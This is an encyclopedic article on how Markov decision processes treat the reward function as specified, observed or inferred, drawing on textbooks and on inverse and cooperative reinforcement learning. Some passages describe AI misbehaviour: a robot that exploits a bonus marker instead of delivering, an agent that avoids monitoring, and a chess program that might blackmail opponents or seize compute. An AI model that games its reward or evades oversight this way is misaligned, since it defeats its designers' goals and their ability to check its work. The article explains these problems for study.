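# Known and Unknown Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes

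## Markov decision processes and where the reward comes from

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now also used in economics, ecology, health care and telecommunications. In artificial intelligence it is the standard model for machines that plan several steps ahead or learn by trial and error. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied chains of random events in which each event depends only on the one before it.

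An MDP includes a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the machine might do, so that doing well means collecting a high total. In most of the theory, either someone fixes this function in advance or the machine receives its value from its surroundings at every step. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and a number of his colleagues instead want machines that serve people to start from the assumption that the people have the reward function and the machine has to learn it. How much this difference matters depends on what the reward function does inside an MDP, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

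### The parts of the model

Computer scientists call the decision-maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by four items: a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state; and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the immediate reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s. Most treatments add a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent in an MDP may be very unsure what its actions will lead to, but it always knows its current state.

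The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, which is the Markov property. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's battery charge affects what it can do next, the state must include that charge.

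The agent tries to maximise its expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which slightly favors speed. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never stops. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever sums to 1/(1 − γ). When each run is certain to end, as in a delivery or a game of chess, γ can be 1, and the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

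A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there on. In a finite MDP at least one policy does as well as or better than every other policy from every starting state. That policy is optimal, and its value function, V∗, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

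V∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · (r + γ V∗(s′))

Here s is the current state, a is an action available in it, s′ is a possible next state and r is a possible reward. The term p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of s′ and r when the agent takes action a in state s, and Σ sums over all combinations of s′ and r. The brackets contain the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The operator maxₐ selects the action with the largest sum. A state's value is therefore the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state when the agent takes the best action.

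An MDP with n states gives n such equations in n unknowns. One way to solve them, value iteration, starts by setting every value to zero, computes the right-hand side for every state, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats until the values stop changing. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if no value changes by more than a small amount ε in a round, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by less than 2εγ/(1 − γ) in any state. Once the agent has V∗, it needs to look only one step ahead and take whichever action attains the maximum. The method is exact but does not scale. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day.

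### A delivery robot and a flowerbed

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a garden. It can take a short route of 2 steps, which crosses a flowerbed, or a long route of 6 steps, which goes around. Each step earns a reward of −1, and crossing the flowerbed adds a further reward of −c. Rewards are not discounted, and the run ends when the robot delivers the parcel.

The values follow by working backwards from the end. After delivery there is nothing more to gain or lose, so that state has value 0. A robot standing in the flowerbed is one step from the door and has value −1. On the path around, the last position before the door has value −1, the one before it −2, and so on back to −5 for the first position. The only real decision comes at the start, where the Bellman equation reads

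V∗(start) = max( −1 − c − 1, −1 − 5 ) = max( −2 − c, −6 ).

| Cost of crossing, c | Return, short route | Return, long route | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −6 | cross |
| 4 | −6 | −6 | either |
| 10 | −12 | −6 | go around |

The garden, the robot and the effects of its movements are the same in every row. Only one number in the reward function differs, and the best policy reverses when that number passes 4. The robot therefore could not work out which way to go from a perfect map of the garden alone.

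Other changes to the reward function that look harmless can have the same effect. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, each step gives +1 instead of −1. The short route now returns 2 − c and the long one 6, so the robot goes around even if nobody cares about the flowers, because extra steps now add reward. (In a process that never ends, with γ below 1, adding a constant to every reward shifts all values equally and doesn't change the best policy.) If the robot instead gets +1 on delivery and nothing otherwise, both routes return 1 and it has no reason to prefer either. Sutton and Barto set a similar puzzle about a robot that gets a point for escaping a maze but never learns to escape faster.

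### Reward written down

All of this assumed that c was known, as it is in planning. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the planning problem as finding the best way to behave given a reward structure and a complete and correct model of how the world works. The robot's designers set c = 10 in the program, so the robot has nothing to learn about the reward. The program solves the Bellman equation, and the robot goes around the bed on its first morning without having touched a flower.

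The remaining problem is computation, which may still be hard. Sutton and Barto compare such an agent to a person who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but still cannot solve it. The model does not cover whether the designers entered the right number. If the garden's owner would put the damage at 10 but the program has 0, the robot will cross the bed every day and will be acting optimally according to its own reward function.

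### Reward observed

In reinforcement learning the agent usually starts without the transition probabilities and without the reward function. It acts, and after each step the environment sends back a number. Murphy gives one of the simplest learning rules, known as temporal difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + η (r + γ V(s′) − V(s))

The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s. When it takes a step from s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it compares V(s) with a new estimate, r plus the discounted value of s′, and moves V(s) a fraction η of the way towards it. This update uses only the reward r for the step just taken, not the function R, so the agent can learn an excellent policy without ever representing a reward function.

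In the garden, the robot tries the short route and receives a reward of −11 for stepping into the flowerbed. If the reward is the same every time, the robot can learn it from one crossing. If the reward is noisy, the robot has to cross several times and average the results, which get closer to the true value with more crossings. Either way, it damages some flowers in order to learn. This is why much of reinforcement learning concerns exploration, which involves deciding when to try an action whose reward is still uncertain and when to stay with one that has given high rewards so far.

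Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent because the agent must not be able to change it at will, but they add that the agent often knows quite a bit about how its reward is computed. An agent can therefore know part of the reward function in advance and learn the rest, so the line between planning and reinforcement learning is not sharp.

### A random reward and an unknown reward function

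A robot can know the reward function completely even when the rewards are random. Suppose that crossing the bed brings no penalty half the time and a penalty of 20 the other half, and that the robot knows these odds. It cannot predict the penalty for the next crossing, but it knows that the expected penalty is 10. The short route therefore has an expected return of −12, and the robot should go around. The Bellman equation already covers this case, since it sums over the possible rewards r as well as the next states. Watching a hundred crossings would teach the robot nothing about the reward function, because it already knows the odds.

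When the reward function is unknown, there is a fixed fact about the penalty for crossing that the agent does not know. What the agent learns from one crossing applies to every later one, so information has a value that it does not have when the only uncertainty is chance.

Many problems involve both randomness and unknown quantities. The standard example is the bandit, named after the slot machine. Each arm pays 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and the gambler does not know the probabilities. Pulling an arm repeatedly reduces the gambler's uncertainty about its probability, but the outcome of the next pull remains random.

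### When the signal sometimes fails

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent sees a reward after every step. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption often fails in practice because sensors break, human supervisors are busy, and there may be no scoring at all after deployment. In a monitored MDP, a second process called the monitor controls whether the agent sees the reward. At each step it either passes on the true reward or withholds it, in which case the agent receives a blank instead of a number. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) observes that the ordinary MDP is the special case in which the monitor always passes on the reward.

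A blank, where the agent earns a reward but does not see its value, is different from a reward of zero. In many games almost every move earns zero and only the last one earns something. Such rewards are sparse, but the player sees all of them. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who hands out the reward and then leaves the room. The agent no longer sees its rewards, but the task is unchanged and the supervisor would still give the same marks if present. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) has an example in which the agent can press a button to switch monitoring on, but is penalized for it. Once the agent knows where the rewarding cell is, its best policy is to go there with monitoring off and collect a reward it never sees.

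The difficulty becomes serious when the agent can never observe some rewards, whatever it does. Kazemipour and colleagues call such a problem unsolvable. In their example, an agent chooses among three directions. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, and the agent can never see which. A family of reward functions therefore fits everything the agent will ever observe, and no amount of exploring narrows it down. They have the agent assume the worst member of the family, so it takes the gold. This convention is sensible, but the agent's observations can't show whether the assumption is true.

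### Reward inferred

Now suppose the agent never observes a reward. After crossing the flowerbed, the robot can see the broken stems and every other physical consequence, but still not know whether anybody minds. To learn anything about c, it needs evidence from what people do and say.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) sets this up formally. The reward function contains a parameter θ (theta), which determines which of many possible reward functions is the true one. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot does not. The paper describes both as "receiving" the same reward at every step, which could mislead readers who come from reinforcement learning. The reward is the standard by which the pair succeeds or fails, but the robot never observes it. The robot's policy takes as input the past states and both agents' past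 actions, but not rewards.

The same physical event can be treated as the reward itself or as evidence about the reward. If the owner presses a button marked "bad" when the robot steps on a tulip, an engineer can wire the button to the reward input. The press is then the reward, and a robot that prevented it would lose nothing. The engineer can instead treat the press as a human action that makes some values of θ more probable than others. The damage to the tulip then counts the same even if the owner presses by mistake or is out.

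### Hidden states, priors and beliefs

The partially observable MDP (POMDP) is the usual tool for reasoning about something the agent cannot see. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by adding to an MDP a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after a given action has led to a given state. The agent cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Its belief before new evidence is the prior, and its belief afterwards is the posterior. To update its belief by Bayes' rule, the agent computes the probability of each state after its last action, multiplies that by the probability of the observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

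Their example is a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. The agent initially believes it is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Because it would most likely have reached the goal from cell 2, it probably didn't start there. It now assigns probability 0.10 to being in cell 1 and 0.45 each to cells 2 and 4. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.74. Such an agent will sometimes act purely to learn. For example, stopping to ask the way takes time, but the optimal policy does it whenever the answer is worth more than the delay.

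In that corridor the reward function is fully known, and only the agent's position is hidden. We can model an unknown reward function by adding θ to the state. The garden has eight positions, counting the start and the door, so two candidate values of c would give sixteen hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their two-player problem reduces to a POMDP whose size is likewise the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. They also prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its belief about θ.

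On this view, an agent updates a posterior whether it observes the reward or infers it, and only the evidence differs. In Murphy's treatment of the bandit, the history from which the agent computes its posterior includes the rewards. A gambler who starts with a uniform prior over payout probabilities and sees three wins and one loss estimates the probability of a win at 2/3, and after enough pulls the prior hardly matters. When the history contains no rewards, the agent can update only through a model of human behaviour, and a mistaken model can move the posterior in the wrong direction. If people provide no evidence either, the posterior remains equal to the prior. The agent facing the snake and the treasure chest is always in this position, so what it should do depends on whether it has a prior. Under the worst-case rule it takes the gold. If it has a prior under which the chest is probable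 enough, and the chest is valuable enough, going left maximises expected return.

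## What the textbooks say about the reward function

The main textbooks on sequential decisions assume that someone has already specified the reward function. In operations research, the analyst who builds the model specifies it. In reinforcement learning, the reward formally comes from the environment, although a designer has usually written the part that computes it. Some books add a late section on cases where nobody can write the reward down. The biggest departure is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the first chapter of the fourth edition (2020), they question the assumption that the objective is already specified, though most of the later chapters rely on it.

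### The reward as part of the model

Martin Puterman wrote *Markov Decision Processes*, a standard reference in operations research. In a draft textbook chapter, Puterman and Chan (2021) list five components of an MDP: decision epochs (the moments at which someone has to choose), states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. They write that one needs to identify each of these to apply the model to a concrete example. The analyst therefore finds out what the rewards are before the calculation starts, just as with the states.

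David Poole and Alan Mackworth take the same approach in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023). In the section *Decision Processes*, they define the reward function as one of the four parts of an MDP and then give an example. Every weekend, Sam chooses between partying and relaxing. When Sam is healthy, partying has a reward of 10 and relaxing a reward of 7. When Sam is sick, partying has a reward of 2 and relaxing a reward of 0. Partying always has the higher immediate reward, but a healthy Sam stays healthy with probability 0.7 after partying and 0.95 after relaxing. With a discount factor of 0.8, the expected return for a healthy Sam is 35.71 from partying and 35.10 from relaxing. For a sick Sam, it is 22.0 from partying and 23.81 from relaxing, so the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick.

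Poole and Mackworth write that Sam "estimates" both the probabilities and the rewards, but the calculation treats both as exact. The two returns for a healthy Sam are so close that a small error in the rewards could change which action is best. If relaxing when healthy is really worth 7.7 rather than 7, the best policy is to relax every weekend. Sam might notice the error after a few quiet weekends, but a machine that planned from the original numbers would have no way to detect it.

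The same section shows how much of a reward function is the modeller's own construction. Poole and Mackworth list the assumptions under which a discounted sum of rewards can represent someone's preferences. One is that preferences about the first two periods do not depend on what comes later, which rules out, for example, wanting a left shoe now only if the right shoe arrives next week. They call the assumptions "quite strong" and add that it is standard to engineer the rewards to make them true.

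In their POMDP, the agent cannot see the current state, but here too it can see its rewards, along with the history of its observations and actions. The robot in the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined cannot observe its rewards.

Poole and Mackworth do discuss rewards that are wrong in a later section of the book, *Social Impact*, which considers accidents that result from poor design. A delivery robot should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. If its designers ask only for speed, the optimal policy may include some of these side effects, and there are too many ways to go wrong for the designers to list them all. This is the same problem as the garden robot with c = 0. The designers have specified the reward badly, but the robot still treats it as known.

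### The reward as a signal from outside

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward values rather than the reward function itself, as in Murphy's temporal difference rule. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, contains the best-known statement of the general idea, the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal the agent receives. Researchers have since restated it as a theorem that holds under certain conditions.

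The reward signal comes from the environment in the diagram, but people choose it in Sutton and Barto's examples. Researchers who want a robot to walk give it a reward proportional to its forward motion. A robot that collects empty cans might get +1 for each can and a negative reward when it bumps into something or when somebody yells at it. The yell is itself the reward, like a press of the button marked "bad" when an engineer wires that button to the reward input.

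Sutton and Barto warn that the reward should specify what the agent must achieve, not give hints about how to achieve it. A chess program should get a reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces while losing the game.

In the garden example, suppose the designer wants the robot to go around the flowerbed and adds a bonus of 3 whenever it steps onto a marker halfway along the path. Stepping off the marker and back on loses 2 for the two steps and earns another 3, a net gain of 1. The robot therefore gets the most reward by going back and forth forever and never delivering the parcel.

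### Designing the signal

The second edition of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) returns to the subject about 400 pages later, in section 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals". They use the phrase to mean designing the part of the environment that computes each reward and sends it to the agent. They consider this easy when the goal is a high score in a well-defined game, and hard when the goal is something like a useful household robot. They also warn that agents can discover unexpected ways to make the environment deliver reward, some of them dangerous.

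In practice, they write, designers often choose a reward signal by informal trial and error. If the agent learns the wrong thing, or learns too slowly, the designer changes the signal and tries again, judging the results by the criteria the signal is meant to capture. The designer is therefore learning about the reward function, while the agent optimises each version as if it were final.

For a designer who wants to speed up learning without adding bonuses, Sutton and Barto recommend leaving the reward alone and giving the agent an initial guess at the values:

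v̂(s, w) = wᵀx(s) + v₀(s)

Here v̂ is the agent's estimate of the value of state s, v₀ is the designer's guess, x(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state, and w is the list of weights the agent learns. If the weights start at zero, the agent begins with the designer's guess and corrects it from experience. In the garden, the designer could set v₀ high along the path instead of giving a bonus at the marker. The robot would favor the path at first, but it would receive only −1 per step for going back and forth, so learning would lower the estimates. Sutton and Barto caution that such a guess does not always speed up learning.

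Another option is to automate the trial and error. A program generates a reward signal, trains an agent on it, and scores the agent's behaviour by a separate "high-level" objective that represents what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto report from such experiments that the agent's goal should not always be the same as the designer's, because an agent with limited time, computing power or information can get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. They compare this to evolution. Animals cannot observe their own evolutionary fitness or measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes instead.

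This result implies that a designer who knew exactly what they wanted could still do badly by using it directly as the reward signal. Likewise, a machine that had learned exactly what people want might need some other signal to learn the task well.

Sutton and Barto are also sceptical of POMDP belief states, the usual tool for reasoning about an unknown reward. In the preceding section of their book, they note that the approach is popular in theoretical work but object that its assumptions and computational complexity scale poorly. They conclude that "we do not recommend it as an approach to artificial intelligence". Their objection is about hidden states of the world, but it also applies when a designer handles an unknown reward parameter θ by adding it to the hidden state.

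### Learning the reward from an expert

Section 17.4 contains one paragraph on what to do when the designer does not know what the rewards should be. If the agent can observe an expert, Sutton and Barto suggest two methods. The agent can copy the expert directly, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to extract a reward signal from the expert's behaviour and then learn a policy from that signal. They add that nobody can recover the expert's reward exactly, because a policy can be optimal for many different rewards. For example, every policy is optimal when the reward is the same for every state and action. IRL also requires knowledge of how the environment works and has to solve the whole decision problem several times.

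Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray devote chapter 18, *Imitation Learning*, of *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022) to problems in which the reward function is not given. They write in its first sentence that the earlier chapters assume either that the reward function is known or that the agent receives rewards as it interacts with the environment. In this chapter they drop that assumption because, for some applications, an expert may find it easier to demonstrate the desired behaviour than to specify a reward function.

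The first methods in the chapter use no reward. Behavioural cloning fits a policy that makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Small mistakes, however, lead the agent into situations the expert never entered. For example, a program trained on the laps of a racing driver who never drifts onto the grass has no information about how to get back on the track. Other methods in the chapter reduce this problem by repeatedly asking the expert what to do in the situations the agent reaches.

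Section 18.4 turns to IRL. The method assumes that the expert is maximising an unknown reward that is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s, a) = φᵀβ(s, a)

The vector β(s, a) records which features are present when the agent takes action a in state s, and φ contains the unknown weights. Under any policy, each feature has an expected discounted total over a run. If μ is the vector of these totals, the policy's expected return is φᵀμ. The program estimates the expert's totals from demonstrations and looks for a weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest possible margin. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies tried, and repeats until the margin is close to zero.

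In the garden, we use two features, taking a step and crossing the flowerbed, and leave out discounting as before. Suppose the owner demonstrates the long route, with totals (6, 0), and the program first tries the short route, with totals (2, 1). The margin is 6φ₁ − (2φ₁ + φ₂), or 4φ₁ − φ₂. The weights that maximize it are about 0.97 for each step and −0.24 for crossing. With these weights, the long route has the higher return, so the robot goes around the bed as the owner does, and the procedure stops.

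The robot behaves correctly, but the reward it has learned is wrong. The learned weights imply that the owner enjoys long walks and slightly dislikes broken flowers, whereas in the original example each step has a reward of −1 and crossing the flowerbed has a reward of −10. The error would show in a garden without a flowerbed, where the robot would still choose the longer route.

Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge in section 18.5 that the method is underspecified, since several policies can match the expert's feature totals. They then present maximum entropy IRL, which chooses the policy among these that spreads its probability most evenly over possible runs. This determines which policy to prefer but adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

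Both textbooks treat IRL as a preliminary stage. The program estimates a reward function, then plans or learns with the methods of the earlier chapters as if the estimate were the true function. A robot that followed this procedure would be as certain of its reward function as one whose designer had specified it, so it would have no reason to stop partway through a task and ask whether its owner objects.

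### Russell and Norvig before 2020

Russell and Norvig's book covers the whole of AI, and the website for its third edition (2009) listed over 1,000 schools that had used the book. In that edition's preface, Russell and Norvig present AI as the study of agents, meaning systems that sense their surroundings and act on them. They describe learning as "extending the reach of the designer into unknown environments". In this description, the agent has to learn about its surroundings.

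Russell and Norvig's list of changes in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* includes more emphasis on environments that the agent can only partly observe, and new models for cases in which it is uncertain what objects exist. The list does not include uncertainty about the objective, though the edition does mention existential risk and the Singularity, the idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence. By 2014 Russell was saying publicly that aligning machines' values with ours should be an intrinsic part of the field's mainstream agenda.

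### What the fourth edition changed

In section 1.1.5 of the fourth edition, "Beneficial machines", Russell and Norvig discuss what they call the standard model, in which people give the machine a fully specified objective and the machine pursues it. They write that this has been a useful guide since the field began but is "probably not the right model in the long run". Tasks such as chess or finding the shortest path come with an objective built in, but outside such tasks it becomes harder and harder to state the objective completely and correctly.

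Russell and Norvig's example is a self-driving car. One might tell it to reach the destination safely, but driving always carries some risk from other drivers and equipment failure, so a car with safety as a strict goal would stay in the garage. The designer has to decide how much risk to accept for how much progress, and settle other trade-offs, such as how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake for its passenger's sake. They consider these questions difficult to answer in advance.

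Russell and Norvig also return to chess, where they nearly contradict Sutton and Barto, who treat a reward for winning alone as the natural choice. Russell and Norvig argue that a program with this reward, if it could reason and act beyond the board, might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make distracting noises, or take over extra computing power. They regard such behaviour as a logical consequence of making winning the sole objective. Both books can be right, because Sutton and Barto's program can only move pieces, and a reward that is safe for an agent with few available actions may be unsafe for one with many.

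The fourth edition also rejects trial and error as a general remedy for a wrong objective. In a laboratory or a simulator, people can easily reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Russell and Norvig argue that this is no longer viable for increasingly capable systems in the real world, where a wrong objective does damage before anyone corrects it. They propose instead a machine that pursues our objectives but is uncertain what they are. Such a machine, they say, has an incentive to be cautious, ask permission, learn our preferences by observation and defer to human control.

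In section 1.5 they quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be quite sure of the purpose we put into a machine. They propose putting no definite purpose into the machine at all. They also admit that almost all AI research has followed the standard model, and that therefore "almost all of the technical material in this edition reflects that intellectual framework".

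### Where the new view enters the book

Russell and Norvig name four chapters that contain early results within the new framework. The chapter numbers are from the US edition, and the Global Edition orders some chapters differently.

| Topic | US edition | Global Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown preferences and the off switch | chapter 16 | section 15.7, p. 543 |
| Assistance games | chapter 18 | chapter 17, from p. 589 |
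| Inverse reinforcement learning | chapter 22 | section 23.6, p. 863 |
| Difficulties with human preferences, in the chapter on ethics and safety | chapter 27 | chapter 28, from p. 1032 |

The first of these entries includes the result that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. In an assistance game, a human has an objective and a machine tries to achieve it without initially knowing what it is. The material on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) covers methods for learning about people's preferences from their choices.

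The chapter on ethics and safety raises two difficulties for the new view. People's choices depend on their preferences through a very complex cognitive architecture, so it is hard to infer their preferences from their choices. People also may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group, in which case it may be unclear what the machine should do for them.

In the Global Edition, which has more than 1,000 pages of text, "Unknown Preferences" takes up about four pages and "Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning" about three. Assistance games do not have a numbered section. Section 26.8, which spends seven pages on humans and robots, is also relevant because Russell and Norvig single out human–robot interaction as a field where objectives are especially hard to specify.

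"Unknown Preferences" comes at the end of the chapter on simple, one-off decisions. The next chapter introduces MDPs and covers sequential decision problems, algorithms for MDPs, bandits and POMDPs, but none of its sections has a heading about an unknown reward. A student who goes straight to that chapter will therefore learn much the same model as in the other textbooks.

Pearson's later reissue, the Global Edition published on July 29, 2024, is still the fourth edition, and its table of contents has the same sections on unknown preferences and inverse reinforcement learning.

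### Books that start from a learned reward

Two specialised books, Nathan Lambert's book on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the Stanford text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a learned reward. In RLHF, developers collect people's judgements of a system's outputs and fit a reward model to them, usually a neural network that predicts how good an output is. They then train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. Nobody has to write the reward as a formula, and the environment does not supply it.

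This makes the unknown reward central to the subject, but it does not by itself produce a machine that acts on its uncertainty. If developers fit the reward model and then hold it fixed, the system trains against a single reward function, as it does after IRL in the general textbooks. The kind of machine Russell and Norvig propose would have to keep track of its uncertainty about the reward while it acts.

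| Book | Year | Status of the reward | Where it treats an unknown or doubtful reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puterman and Chan, draft chapter | 2021 | The analyst identifies it before applying the model | Not part of the basic model |
| Sutton and Barto, 2nd edition | 2018 | The environment sends it; a designer chooses it | Section 17.4, pp. 469–472 |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 2022 | Known or received until chapter 18 | Chapter 18, from p. 355; IRL from p. 361 |
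| Poole and Mackworth, 3rd edition | 2023 | Part of the definition of an MDP | Section 13.10, on badly specified rewards |
| Russell and Norvig, 3rd edition | 2009 | Standard model | Not among the changes listed in the preface |
| Russell and Norvig, 4th edition | 2020 | Standard model in almost all technical material, but doubted in chapter 1 | Sections 1.1.5 and 1.5; chapters 16, 18, 22 and 27 (US edition) |

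## The case for treating the reward as given

Researchers who take the reward function as given mostly agree that a good one is hard to write. They argue that a theory of decision-making gains a great deal by leaving that job to others. Some add that an unknown reward fits into the existing theory anyway.

### One theory for every goal

A well-posed reinforcement learning problem needs only a bounded function that assigns numbers to states, or to states and actions. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, concedes that this leaves out where rewards come from and how they relate to anybody's preferences. But he calls this omission "a distinct advantage" because it let researchers develop the theory without assuming anything about the source of the reward.

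The reward function R does not appear in the error bound for value iteration, 2εγ/(1 − γ), so the same proof covers a delivery robot, a chess program and a hospital's drug-dosing schedule.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) use the game of Go as an example. Researchers had long worked on openings, shape, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective. The program AlphaZero instead learned from a single reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before the end. It discovered new openings, and the same method learned chess and shogi.

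Barto adds that the agent in this theory is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The part that computes the reward, which he calls the critic, counts as part of the environment even when it is inside the animal's brain. The learning algorithm is the same whether the critic responds to food, surprise or praise. A designer could also use a critic that estimates what people want. On this view, learning people's preferences is a separate problem, and existing algorithms can use the result as their reward.

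The weakness is that these guarantees hold for whichever reward function the program contains, including a mistaken one such as c = 0 in the garden. The argument also assumes that finding the reward and acting on it are separate jobs. This is false when the robot can learn about c by asking or watching the owner, because the best action then depends partly on what the robot would learn from it.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

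A general theory of rewards is of little use unless rewards can express most goals. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that rewards can express all goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" defines a history as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference ordering over histories. Because chance affects what happens, the ordering must also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The environment is separate from the goal and only limits which histories can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good at every horizon beyond some point. This definition covers tasks that end and tasks that do not.

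Four of the conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent | Having no view at all on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples |
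| Independence | If you prefer A to B, mixing both with the same third outcome at the same odds does not change that | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a coin toss for banana or chocolate to one for apple or chocolate |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk to the cat, however small, for a faster delivery |

A preference that satisfies all four has a utility function u, which gives each history a number such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected u. We could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises u. But this amount may depend on everything that happened earlier, while the reward in an MDP must depend only on the latest step.

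Bowling and colleagues therefore add an axiom about time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires that this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that does not depend on A or B. In terms of utility,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

where t·A means step t followed by A. Suppose γ(t) is 1. The agent is then indifferent between a coin toss for t·A or B and a coin toss for t·B or A. In both cases t delays one of the two histories, and the agent does not care which.

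The usual return follows from this equation. Let B be the empty history, which has utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of step t alone. Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

so the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has this form if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. The rewards are then unique up to a positive scale factor, so −1 per step and −10 for the flowerbed describe the same goal as −2 and −20. The preferences also fix the discount factor, which may differ from step to step, whereas in most textbooks the designer picks one number.

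Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had asked a similar question about someone whose past never changes how they rank possible futures. One might expect a plain sum of rewards to represent such preferences. They prove that in general each step needs two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that comes after it:

u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t) · u(A)

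A plain sum, with every m equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Additivity implies that you can choose the best way to complete each part of a path while ignoring the parts already fixed.

Suppose guests arrive in the garden, and from then on the owner minds every delay and every broken flower three times as much. With c = 10, the long route then has a utility of −18 and the short route −36, so the robot should still go around. But saving one step after the guests arrive is worth as much as saving three steps before. Fixed rewards of −1 per step cannot express this, but it can be expressed with a multiplier of 3 on the guests' arrival or a larger state that records whether guests are present. Bowling and colleagues exclude multipliers above 1. They prove that, given their other four axioms, their time axiom without this upper limit is equivalent to requiring that the past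 not affect how someone ranks futures.

The axioms rule out some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. Some constraints and some kinds of risk aversion also break an axiom. Sutton said of incomparable goals in an earlier interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), that people are good at trading off a good home life against a good work life, even if they say they do not know how to weigh the two. He intends to keep a single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can.

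Another objection is that people are irrational. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. Someone can have a goal that satisfies every axiom and pursue it badly. This answer protects the theorem, but it also means a person's behaviour may be poor evidence of their goal.

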